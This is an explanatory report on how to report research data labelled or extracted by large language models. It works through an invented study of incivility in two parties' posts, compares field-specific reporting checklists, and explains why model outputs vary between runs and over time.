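# Reproducible reporting of research data processed with large language models

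## What has to be checkable when a language model processes research data

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to written instructions. Researchers in medicine, the social sciences, software engineering and other empirical fields now use LLMs to turn documents into data. A clinical team might use a model to pull drug doses and side effects from several thousand patient records into a table (extraction). A political scientist might use one to mark each of several thousand speeches as for or against a policy (annotation, which social scientists call coding). In both cases the model's output becomes a column in a dataset, which the researchers then use in a downstream analysis, such as a regression or a comparison of groups.

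In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. Those 27 papers contained 50 measurement tasks, 47 of them annotation, and most commonly used the results in their primary analysis. Checking such a finding therefore requires checking how the labels were produced, which is possible only if the paper reports enough about the process.

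### An invented study of two parties

Suppose a research team has 10,000 social media posts by politicians, 5,000 each from Party A and Party B, and wants to know which party's politicians are less civil. The team writes a codebook, the definitions and rules for assigning labels. A post is uncivil if it insults, ridicules or threatens a person or group; harsh criticism of a policy is not enough. The team puts the codebook into a prompt, the full text the model receives, including any system instructions and worked examples. A script sends the prompt once for each post, with the post at the end, and stores the model's answer, "civil" or "uncivil". The team also draws 500 of the posts at random and has two trained assistants label them without seeing the model's answers. The team can use this validation sample to measure how often the model is wrong.

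Say the model marks 1,000 of Party A's posts as uncivil and 750 of Party B's. The shares are 20% and 15%, a gap of five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 6.5 points if one treats the posts as independent. The team could also fit a logistic regression,

logit P(*y* = 1) = α + β*x*,

where *y* is 1 for an uncivil post and *x* is 1 for Party A. Here β is the logarithm of (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.15/0.85), or about 0.35, so the odds that a post is uncivil are about 1.4 times as high for Party A. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the same regression for a close relative of this question: whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

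The narrow confidence interval covers only the chance variation expected with 5,000 posts per side, and it is calculated as if all 10,000 labels were correct.

### An instrument that the researcher builds

"We labelled the posts with ChatGPT" leaves out most of what this study did. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, points out that the name "ChatGPT" can refer to different underlying models, each with several versions. A fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, is called a snapshot. The team also had to choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. It also needed a rule for turning answers into labels, since a model may return "uncivil, though only mildly" or refuse to answer.

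All these choices together make up the configuration. Baumann and colleagues write φ for a configuration and Φ for the set of all reasonable configurations. If θ\* is the true answer to the research question and θ̂(φ) is the answer that configuration φ leads to, the researcher's answer is wrong whenever θ̂(φ) ≠ θ\*. A published result is θ̂ at a single φ, one of many that the researcher could have defended. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) has a slightly different list of choices, which adds the source of the human labels that the model is measured against. The source matters because the same model can have different error rates when measured against labels from experts and labels from crowd workers.

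Even the most routine of these choices can change a result. Desai and colleagues describe one paper that discarded texts that set off a content filter, and another that queried the model repeatedly until it returned a number. In the two-party study, the nastiest posts are the most likely to set off a filter. Suppose the filter blocks 100 of the 1,000 uncivil posts from Party A and 20 of the 750 from Party B, and the team drops them. The uncivil shares become 900 of 4,900 and 730 of 4,980, and the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.7, even though the team has not changed the model, the codebook or the statistics. This is why Desai and colleagues describe a researcher who prompts an LLM as constructing a specific measuring instrument rather than using a universal one.

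Hiring coders also involves choices, and coders are not consistent either. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, remind critics of LLMs that two trained people will produce different labels from the same codebook, and that one person would probably label some texts differently a year later. Desai and colleagues think the important difference arises when the concept is vague. Human coders may share an understanding of it from their training or from meetings about hard cases. An LLM's reading comes from an opaque mixture of patterns in its training data, and nobody can trace it to a school of thought or an identifiable group of people. One published prompt in their collection asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". A research assistant given that instruction would probably have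 asked questions, and the answers would have ended up in the codebook. With a model, the script can collect every label without anyone having decided what "offensive" means.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides good evidence on the other side. The team took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave identical codebooks to 13 LLMs, crowd workers and three PhD students (themselves). The recent LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed among themselves mostly on texts that also divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer attentive human coders. But they gave everyone a written codebook and barred the students from discussing difficult cases, which removed the advantage that Desai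 and colleagues credit to humans. Their results are therefore little guide to one-word prompts. Both teams stress the importance of the codebook, and when Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague one, agreement rose among humans and between humans and models.

The team could instead have used a fixed program that flags every post containing a word from a list of 200 insults. Anyone with the list would get the same labels and could see the reason for each. Nakamura and colleagues call such rules trivially replicable but note that they usually sacrifice validity, meaning that they measure the concept badly. A word list misses sarcasm, and it flags a politician who quotes abuse she received. An LLM can take context into account, but nobody can look up the rule it applies. It may also return different labels on a second run, even at temperature zero, and its provider can change or withdraw it.

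### Four things a reader may want to check

A sceptical reader of the two-party study has four quite separate checks available. They call for different materials.

| Check | What the reader does | What the authors have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Runs the statistics again on the saved labels | One row per post with its party and label; a record of dropped posts; the analysis code |
| Rerun | Sends the same posts to the same model again | The posts; snapshot, means of access and dates; exact prompt and system instructions; settings and number of runs; the rule that turns answers into labels |
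| Vary | Tries another reasonable model, prompt or setting | The posts and codebook; the validation sample; the analysis code; a list of the configurations the authors tried |
| Validate | Tests whether the labels capture incivility | A definition of the concept; the codebook; the human labels and an account of how the humans made them; any outside measure of the same thing |

Recomputing requires no language model, so it is the easiest check and the one most likely to remain possible in ten years. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommended that researchers share the intermediate results of any step that is nondeterministic and that others cannot reproduce even in principle. Labels from an LLM that the provider has since withdrawn fit that description. In *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World*, Vilhuber, a data editor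 who verifies results for a learned society in economics, considers this a familiar case, because economists who call online services mostly use them to acquire or encode data, and an archive can keep the output like any other file.

Recomputing a published result often fails to reproduce it exactly. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes open research, reports that a large programme on published claims in the social and behavioural sciences reproduced about half of those it tested precisely, and roughly three quarters at least approximately. These figures are for quantitative research in general, not for work with LLMs. Recomputing also can't detect bad labels. If the model mislabelled 600 of Party A's posts, recomputing will produce the same wrong gap every time.

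Rerunning the script tests whether it produces the same labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that a rerun under the same model name may use a different version, because some names, such as those ending in "latest", silently switch to newer ones. The reader also needs to know what counts as a successful rerun when a few hundred labels change. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that the new estimates should fall within margins set in advance, for instance two standard deviations around the original mean performance, with comparable margins for the downstream coefficients. A margin based on standard deviations requires more than one original run. If the two-party team had run its script ten times and reported an average gap of 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, a rerun by an outsider would succeed with a gap of 5.3 points but fail with 6.1.

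Real studies can pass reproducibility checks. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to place parties on six policy dimensions from their manifestos. When they repeated the exercise with the same models three months later, the two sets of scores correlated above 0.95. A correlation would not detect a uniform shift in all the scores, so the levels are worth comparing too. The results also remained consistent when they switched to different, open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

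The table calls that second step varying, and other studies' findings have been less robust to it. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a randomized trial of a literacy programme in which human graders had scored pupils' essays. With the human scores, the effect of the programme was 0.44. When eight LLMs scored the same essays by the same rubric, the effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight were positive and statistically significant, so they support the conclusion that the programme worked, but the differences in size could change a judgement about whether it was worth the money. In their other case, on Russian state television, results from some models confirmed the original finding that the news credits officials with good economic developments, while results from others pointed to the opposite, that it blames them for bad ones. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*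 (2026) also reports significant variation in labels between differently worded prompts that mean the same thing.

Analysts had this kind of freedom long before LLMs, in deciding which cases to exclude or which controls to add. Baumann and colleagues stress that with an LLM it begins earlier, while the researcher is still producing the data. The validation sample belongs in this row of the table because a reader who tries a new configuration must first show that it labels posts about as well as the original. Otherwise, a different result could come from a worse model. Readers also need the list of earlier attempts to tell whether the researchers tried six prompts and kept the one with the largest gap.

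Validation is the hardest check, and passing the other checks does not replace it. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation. The organisations that wrote them had also answered survey questions on the same themes. An LLM scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the scores barely correlated with the organisations' survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

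The model may still have read the submissions correctly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina note that their prompt measured how prominently a text voices a concern, while the survey asked how strong the concern was, and a lobby group may well write one thing for the public and answer differently in a survey. The scores may describe public rhetoric fairly, but they are a poor substitute for attitudes, and five identical runs could not have revealed that.

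The two-party study could have the same problem. Suppose Party A is in opposition and often attacks the government's record. If the model tends to label angry posts as uncivil even when they insult nobody, part of the five-point gap reflects a difference in how much the parties criticize, not in how uncivil they are. The labels would still be consistent across runs, and perhaps across models with the same tendency. To detect the error, researchers have to collect posts that are furious about policy but abuse no one and see how the model labels them. Desai and colleagues list this test among several kinds of evidence on validity, along with comparisons to human labels and to outside quantities that should vary with the concept. None of these checks is possible if the authors never wrote down what they meant by "uncivil".

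### Reproducibility, robustness, replicability

Reproducibility means that the same data, code and model give the same results. Recomputing and rerunning both test it. Robustness means that other reasonable models, prompts or settings lead to the same conclusion from the same data. Replicability means that a new study of the same question, with its own data, reaches a consistent result. For the two parties, that would require new posts, perhaps from the following year. Validity is separate from all three. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), which calls usage across the literature "kind of a mess", gives similar definitions.

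Of the three terms, "reproducibility" and "replicability" cause most of the confusion. The National Academies found that some fields use them interchangeably and that others give them opposite meanings. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main computer science society, adopted definitions that tied "replicability" to reusing the original authors' materials. Political scientists historically used "replication" for all three. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the data, code and model are the same, which is reproducibility in the sense above, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data. Benoit and colleagues describe agreement between different models on the same manifestos as replication "in the true scientific sense", but the Center for Open Science would call it robustness.

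A referee who reads that some labels "replicate" should ask whether the authors kept the posts, the model, or both fixed. Authors can prevent the question by reporting what they did, for example that they sent the same 10,000 posts to the same snapshot again after three months and got a gap of 4.9 points.

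## Reporting checklists by field and what each asks for

Since 2024, researchers in several fields have drawn up lists of the details a paper should give when an LLM has processed its data, so the two-party team can start from these. The main lists all include the exact model version and the exact prompt but otherwise have little in common. A paper can therefore satisfy one list in full and still omit something that another requires.

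### Which list fits which study

The broadest option for psychology, economics, sociology, political science and neighbouring fields is GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026. Political scientists who train or adapt their own models will find the disclosure table by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera more useful. Its nine rows include training data, hardware and rented computing services, and a companion table shows how to fill it in for four kinds of model.

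Management researchers have guidance specifically for LLM annotation. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* (Carlson and Burbano, 2024) explains the main decisions and shows how to test whether a different prompt would change the results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) adds a detailed protocol and a checklist for authors and reviewers.

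In medicine the main checklist is TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate an LLM for healthcare. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 respectively apply to every study. The rest depend on the research design and the task. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that much of the checklist concerns clinical use, such as the patient population, the model's intended place in the care pathway, and patients' involvement in the design. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool needs to report all of this, but some of it will be irrelevant to a team that uses an LLM once to extract drug doses from old records. That team could usefully borrow the GUIDE-LLM item on post-processing. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter medical checklist for studies that report how accurate an LLM is.

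For systematic reviews, the starting point is RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. Four organisations that produce reviews or set standards for them (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) support it in a joint position statement.

COREQ is a 2007 checklist for interview and focus-group studies in qualitative health research. Its only item that touches on LLMs covers the software used to manage the data. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, 2025) describes a plan to develop an extension called COREQ+LLM through a review of published practice, expert voting with a 75% threshold, and a pilot test. Completion was scheduled for December 2025. The plan was to publish the finished checklist through the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines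 for health research.

Software engineering has two lists. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) cover the whole study in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, which they revised in June 2026. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) cover only models and prompts in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, and present their list as a complement to the broader one. According to Baltes and colleagues, the Association for Computing Machinery's 2026 authorship policy also requires the methods section to describe any AI used in the research itself, but not AI that only helped with the writing.

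Machine learning conferences have their own checklists. The NeurIPS checklist covers topics including the description of algorithms, the experimental setup and the statistics. The Association for Computational Linguistics has a similar checklist on responsible research. Authors have to complete the checklist for their venue, but a social scientist with a labelled dataset will still want one that covers the labelling.

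### The 14 items and the vote behind them

Feuerriegel and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals independently over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. A core team of ten wrote 29 candidate items, drawing on earlier studies, how-to papers and existing checklists, including TRIPOD-LLM and the NeurIPS form. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item on a five-point scale from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include". The core team then deleted environmental impact, the only item with a negative average rating, and merged six others into the rest, leaving 22 items.

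In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item and could not abstain. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to pass, a threshold registered in advance. Fourteen items passed. The right-hand column below shows how the invented two-party team might fill in the form.

| Item | Votes to include | The two-party team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What the LLM was used for | 97.5% | Labelling 10,000 posts as civil or uncivil |
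| Degree of automation | 73.8% | Fully automated |
| Model name, provider, size, exact version, access date, source link | 100% | OpenAI, gpt-4o-2024-11-20; size undisclosed; 3–5 March 2025; link |
| Access route; one chat or separate calls | 85.0% | Programming interface (API); a separate call for each post |
| Settings, such as temperature, token limit, seed, number of runs | 93.8% | Temperature 0; 10 tokens; no seed; one run |
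| Customization, such as fine-tuning | 83.8% | None |
| Persistent memory between interactions | 78.8% | None |
| Exact prompts | 98.8% | Appendix A |
| System-wide instructions | 87.5% | Appendix A |
| Handling of personal or sensitive data | 75.0% | Public posts by politicians only |
| Human validation of outputs | 85.0% | Two trained assistants labelled 500 random posts without seeing the model's answers |
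| Post-processing | 77.5% | "Uncivil, though only mildly" counted as uncivil; refusals dropped |
| Code for the LLM calls | 85.0% | Link to repository |
| Funding, free computing and other ties | 72.5% | None |

The GUIDE-LLM instructions recommend completing the form during the study, because model versions and prompts are easy to overlook later. Authors can write "N/A" for items that do not apply, and a study that uses several models needs separate answers for each one.

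Eight items fell short and became optional in the online version. Conversation transcripts came closest, with 66.2%. Among 80 voters that is 53 votes, and 54 would have been enough. The others were:

- bias or other systematic differences in the model's behaviour that could affect the conclusions (60.0%)
- training data leakage, meaning that the model may have seen the test material during training (56.2%)
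- ethical implications (56.2%)
- computing resources (55.0%)
- reasons for choosing the model (53.8%)
- comparison with other models or methods (48.8%)
- reasons for the design of the prompt (36.2%)

Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against items they valued because these would not apply to enough studies. That is a sensible way to build a form for a whole discipline, but it makes the core items a poor guide to what any particular study needs. The optional item on bias comes closest to covering differential error, where the model mislabels one group more often than another. Such error may hardly matter to someone using an LLM to draft survey questions, but it could determine the two-party team's result, so they should treat the item as compulsory.

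The panel was also not independent of the authors, because all of them took part as experts and the organisers offered co-authorship for taking part. Of the 80 voters, 68 were in North America or Europe, despite a special effort to recruit elsewhere. No new items from the first round were kept after discussion, so the core team's draft largely determined what the experts could vote on. Feuerriegel and colleagues disclose all of this.

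### How the other lists decide what is compulsory

Baltes and colleagues set out eight guidelines, which ask researchers to declare the use of an LLM, report the model and its configuration, report the prompts and the surrounding system, share logs, choose suitable metrics, include an open model for comparison, check outputs against human judgement, and discuss limitations. A group of 22 researchers developed the guidelines in meetings every two weeks. Instead of voting, each member had to confirm that they stood behind every recommendation.

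Each guideline separates "must" items, which are usually disclosures, from "should" items, which are usually recommendations about method. For instance, authors must report the settings they chose and should also report those they left at default, since a provider may change the defaults. They must publish their prompts in full, with exceptions for confidential material, and should explain how they arrived at them. Researchers who replace human coders with an LLM must explain whether and how that is justified, and should check a sample against human experts.

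The advice to referees is lenient. A missing version number or setting normally calls for minor revisions, and rejection makes sense only if the gap hides a deeper problem. Referees should ask whether the authors did what was practically possible. For example, a team that used a commercial model cannot publish the model's weights, but it can save the outputs.

To find out what referees want, Korn and colleagues wrote to 612 people who had served on the programme committees of three leading software engineering conferences. Of the 105 who responded, 89 gave complete answers and had reviewed LLM papers. Respondents rated eleven practices as essential, desirable, exceptional or not recommended. The researchers then used statistical comparisons of the ratings to sort the practices into three groups.

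| Group | Practices, with the share of respondents who put each in that group |
|---|---|
| Essential | Name the model (98%); describe the prompts (88%); give the exact version (82%); give the exact prompts (69%); name the prompting techniques (62%); discuss prompts as a threat to validity (61%); justify the prompt (55%) |
| Desirable | Compare several models (61%); report how the prompt was refined (52%); test several prompts and report the results (44%) |
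| Exceptional | Use automated prompt tuning (45%) |

The label "essential" therefore covers very different levels of support. The last three practices in the top row would have failed the two-thirds rule that Feuerriegel and colleagues used. The comparison is rough, because a respondent who chose "desirable" might well have voted "include" in a yes-or-no ballot. But it helps explain why giving reasons for the prompt is a "must" in one list and the least popular item in the other. If two referees make conflicting demands of an author, the cause may be the different voting rules more than a real dispute about method.

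### The lists side by side

The next table compares four checklists, detail by detail. "Required" covers items labelled core, "must" or "essential", and "optional" covers those labelled "should" or "desirable". A paper has to address every required item, but the authors don't have to have done the work it describes. Under GUIDE-LLM, for example, "no human validation" is a complete answer.

| Detail | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | Korn and colleagues | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
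|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Access date | Required | Required | Absent | Required |
| Access route | Required | Optional | Absent | Required |
| Settings | Required | Required | Absent | Required |
| Exact prompt | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Number of runs | Required | Optional | Absent | Required |
| Human validation | Required | Optional | Absent | Absent |
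| Error rates | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| Post-processing | Required | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Code | Required | Optional | Absent | Required (state whether available) |
| Raw outputs | Optional | Optional | Absent | Required (state whether available) |
| Second model | Optional | Optional | Optional | Absent |

The column for Korn and colleagues has many gaps because their subject is narrow. Five of their respondents complained in free-text answers that papers omit settings such as temperature, but settings were not among the practices in the survey and are not in the guideline. The last column covers only the disclosure table by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera. In the surrounding text, they also consider an expert-coded training or validation set necessary for deploying any LLM, and want authors to release it with the codebook.

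### Whether validation has to come with numbers

None of the four lists requires error rates. In the completed form above, the two-party team reports that two assistants labelled 500 posts, but not how often the model disagreed with them. The item's wording does not require that figure.

Feuerriegel and colleagues deliberately set no validation protocol or threshold. They encourage authors to explain whether validation was appropriate, how they did it and what its limits are. They argue that full manual checking may be impractical in a large exploratory study or an AI-assisted literature search, and that human labels can be biased too.

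Those are good reasons not to set a pass mark, but weaker reasons to leave out the numbers. A team that has 500 human labels can compare them with the model's labels in a few lines of code, and a reader who distrusts the human coders can discount the result.

Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with human judges. They cite the usual thresholds for Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, under which researchers discard data below 0.667, draw only tentative conclusions from 0.667 up to 0.8, and treat data at 0.8 or above as reliable. They criticise a proposal to screen tasks for automation using an alpha of 0.5 between models, which they consider far too low. They give less guidance on the size of the validation sample, noting that related fields commonly use 100 comparisons without further justification.

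The paper by Korn and colleagues is better than its own guideline here. They used three LLMs to pick out relevant papers from the conference proceedings, and checked the results against their own manual screening of three years of papers from one conference. Keeping any paper that at least one model selected gave a recall of 98% and a precision of 68%. The filter therefore missed about one relevant paper in fifty. About a third of the papers it kept were irrelevant, but the team could then remove those by hand. From those two figures, a reader can judge whether the filter was good enough for its purpose.

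### Whether a second model is necessary

Support for comparing models is broad but not very strong. Fewer than half of the GUIDE-LLM voters wanted to include a comparison with other models or methods. Among the committee members who responded to Korn and colleagues, 61% considered comparing models desirable and 29% considered it essential.

Baltes and colleagues recommend that the additional model be open-weight, so that outsiders can rerun at least part of the study after a commercial model changes or disappears. For annotation, they also want authors to compare label quality between open and commercial models. They waive the recommendation where the LLM plays only a minor part in the study, or where following it would be impractical, for example because human participants would have to do every task twice.

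The management researchers are more demanding. The protocol by Camuffo and colleagues calls for three kinds of repetition: several prompts, several runs of each prompt, and several models. They argue that an LLM is like a coder, and nobody would report coding reliability based on one coder working once. In their demonstrations, changing things such as the prompt wording or the model shifted outcomes by between 12 and 85 percentage points. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also argue in their text that the output of one or two models is not enough, although their disclosure table has no row for this.

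Running a second model is a good way to expose a fragile result. If one model gives the two-party team a gap of five points and another gives a gap of zero, readers should know. Agreement is less informative because, as Baltes and colleagues warn, the models may share the same biases. Detecting a shared bias requires human labels, so a limited budget is probably better spent on a larger validation sample than on a second model.

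### Studies that use an LLM and studies that test one

The checklists differ partly because they were written for different kinds of study. The two-party study uses the LLM as a tool to learn about politicians, while a study of whether LLMs can fix software bugs has findings about the LLM itself.

Korn and colleagues based their checklist on papers that use LLMs to automate software engineering tasks. These papers usually measure how well the automation works, so the error rate is their result and a reminder to report it would seem unnecessary. When an LLM is only a tool for producing some other result, authors can omit its error rate without the paper looking incomplete. A social scientist who borrows a checklist designed for tests of LLMs should therefore add validation to it.

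COREQ+LLM has the opposite scope. Fehring includes studies in which an LLM helps with interviewing, transcription, coding or interpretation, and excludes those that only evaluate a model. No reporting checklist can settle whether generative AI should be used for reflexive thematic analysis, a method that relies on the researcher's own position and interpretation. Baltes and colleagues cite an open letter in which 419 qualitative researchers reject this use. High agreement with a human coder would not answer their objection, because they do not regard this analysis as labelling. Baltes and colleagues therefore want authors who use LLMs on such material to justify the choice of method as well as report agreement.

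GUIDE-LLM covers both studies that examine LLMs and studies that use them as research tools. The copy of the form in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) lists research object and evaluator among the possible uses of an LLM. Baltes and colleagues divide studies into seven types and vary the requirements by type. In four types, the LLM does research work as an annotator, judge, synthesizer or simulated participant. The other three examine LLMs in software engineering.

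One paper may belong to several types. Baltes and colleagues give the example of DevBench, a code completion benchmark for which GPT-4o wrote the test items, nine models completed them, and o3-mini scored the answers for relevance and helpfulness. Naming only the nine would omit two models that also affected the results. For the same reason, alignment papers in which one model grades another should describe the grader as fully as the model it grades.

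### A complete form and a wrong result

Disclosing everything these checklists ask for does not make a measure valid. Suppose the two-party team answers every GUIDE-LLM item, and its model labels 95% of the 10,000 posts correctly, leaving 500 errors. If all 500 are civil posts by Party A that the model marked as uncivil, Party A really has 500 uncivil posts, not 1,000. Its true share is 10%, against 15% for Party B, so the paper names the wrong party as more uncivil even though the checklist was filled in correctly.

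Camuffo and colleagues point out that even highly accurate labels can bias an estimate if their errors are related to the variables in the analysis. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found a real case when comparing incivility in tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The estimated difference for Republicans was negative with human labels but positive with labels from each of ten LLM configurations. Eight of the ten positive estimates were statistically significant.

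The invented team could have caught its mistake by sorting the errors in a random validation sample by party. A sample of 500 posts would contain about 25 of the errors, all in Party A. No list in the comparison table requires this breakdown. The nearest equivalents are the optional GUIDE-LLM item on bias and a recommendation by Baltes and colleagues to look for systematic biases when comparing an LLM's annotations with human ones.

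Disclosure also does little to stop a researcher from trying prompts until one gives the desired answer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask for a summary of the prompts tested, but concede that their reporting recommendations do not prevent this. Some uses are also bad ideas even when openly reported. Camuffo and colleagues advise against LLM annotation where experts disagree about a concept for substantive reasons, because the model would replace that disagreement with a single set of labels.

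The researchers who wrote the checklists mostly accept these limits. Feuerriegel and colleagues say that reporting the settings is a necessary first step but does not guarantee reproducibility, and they acknowledge that people can fill in any form mechanically. They defend their checklist on practical grounds, because in their experience as supervisors and referees, papers often omit even the model version or the prompt. The audits discussed later in this report measure how often this happens. Korn and colleagues add that nobody has yet tested whether following their guideline makes papers better or easier to reproduce.

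Feuerriegel and colleagues suggest preregistration to address selective prompting. The two-party team could develop its prompt on a few hundred posts with the party names removed, then register the codebook, prompt, model snapshot and planned regression before labelling the remaining posts. Readers could then compare the registered prompt with the published one.

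## Identifying the model, its settings and the variation between runs

Registering a prompt in advance constrains a research team only if the registration also specifies the model. Even then, a second run may give different labels. Researchers therefore have to identify the model precisely enough for someone else to use it, and report how much the labels vary when they repeat a run without changing anything.

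### What to record

The basic entries are the provider, the model's name, its size and the snapshot. Size matters because one name can cover several models. Feuerriegel and colleagues give the example of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, where a single version number can include one model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and another with 70 billion. The performance of the two can differ greatly. If a commercial provider keeps the size secret, the right entry is "undisclosed". The report also needs the dates of the first and last calls, because providers have no duty to announce changes to their models. With these dates, a later reader can match the labels to any change that comes to light.

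Researchers should also record how they accessed the model. The same model can behave differently through a chat website than through an API, because the website may add its own system instructions and have different safety filters. Researchers who can't see the provider's instructions should say so.

Memory also depends on the access route. If an assistant in the two-party study pasted all the posts into a single chat, the model would label the 400th post with the previous 399 in its context, and the order of the posts could affect the labels. Persistent memory can also carry material from one session to the next, so if a researcher discussed the hypothesis with a chatbot on Monday, that conversation might influence Tuesday's labels. Sending each post in a separate API call without memory avoids both problems.

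The settings also belong in the report. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, and a token limit caps the length of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. This setting, called reasoning effort, can change the label. The reasoning can also use up the token limit, so the invented team's limit of ten tokens might leave such a model no room to answer. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that GPT-5 no longer lets users set the temperature. For such a setting, "not adjustable" is a better entry than a blank, which looks like an oversight.

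Finally, the researcher may have altered the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the researcher's own examples, creates a model that nobody else has, so the report needs to give the original snapshot, the training examples and where others can get the fine-tuned model. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Two teams running the 70-billion-parameter Llama can get different labels if one uses a heavily quantized copy.

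### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

An LLM produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities. Camuffo and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability of token *t*,

*p*(*t*) = exp(*z*ₜ / *T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ₛ / *T*),

where *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over every token *s* in the vocabulary. Suppose that for one sarcastic post "uncivil" scores 2.0, "civil" scores 1.6 and everything else is negligible. At a temperature of 1 the probability of "uncivil" is 60%, and at 0.2 it is 88%. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Two runs at temperature 1 will therefore disagree about this post 48% of the time.

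The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. This removes the random draw, so identical scores would always give the same answer, but the scores can change slightly from one call to the next.

The primary technical account of how this happens is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It starts from the fact that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. An LLM's scores come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits.

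Rounding errors alone do not make results vary between runs, though many people end the explanation with them. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a graphics processor can multiply the same two matrices a thousand times and get the same digits each time, because it repeats the same rounding errors in the same order.

The order changes because of batching. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. The researcher cannot see or control who else is using the server.

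A change in the last digits of the token scores usually has no effect. But when the two highest scores are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which token ranks first (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, 2026). Every later token depends on the one that changed, so two long answers can end up very different. One test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* repeated a single prompt at temperature zero and produced 80 different completions. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, it produced only one.

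One-word labels leave less room for variation between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models, batch sizes and graphics processors, and found that numerical variation hardly affected token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the two-party study, a post with a crude insult will probably get the same label in every run, but the sarcastic post may not.

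A seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding, so it does not solve the problem. Temperature zero is not always the best choice either, because it gives the sarcastic post the same label in nearly every run and hides that the model gave competing labels similar probabilities. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit of essay grading, Sunkavalli (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 partly to make the variation between runs measurable, and ran a subset at zero to see how much of that variation came from the random draws.

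### Change over weeks and months

Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling tested the stability of LLM labels over time in *Replication for Language Models*. They gave the same labelling tasks to the same model over several months, and separately repeated one task many times and averaged the output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that results varied substantially in both exercises, with important effects on downstream estimates and their statistical significance. Crowd workers given the task in repeated rounds varied less than the LLMs, except for a Llama model installed on the researchers' own equipment, which varied less than the crowd workers. Barrie (2025) wrote on social media that the paper's first finding was that current uses of language models in political science fall short of basic standards of reproducibility.

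Benoit and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they rescored party manifestos after three months. But they correlated the scores of whole parties, and this correlation can stay high despite errors on individual passages if those errors cancel out.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera accept most of the diagnosis by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling but object to the comparison with humans. They argue that if a local Llama model is more consistent than people, the problem may be with proprietary models more than with LLMs in general. They also consider the comparison unbalanced because it sets several different models against a single pool of crowd workers, which will naturally vary less. They ask whether the human labels would be as stable if researchers repeated the task each month with three new research assistants.

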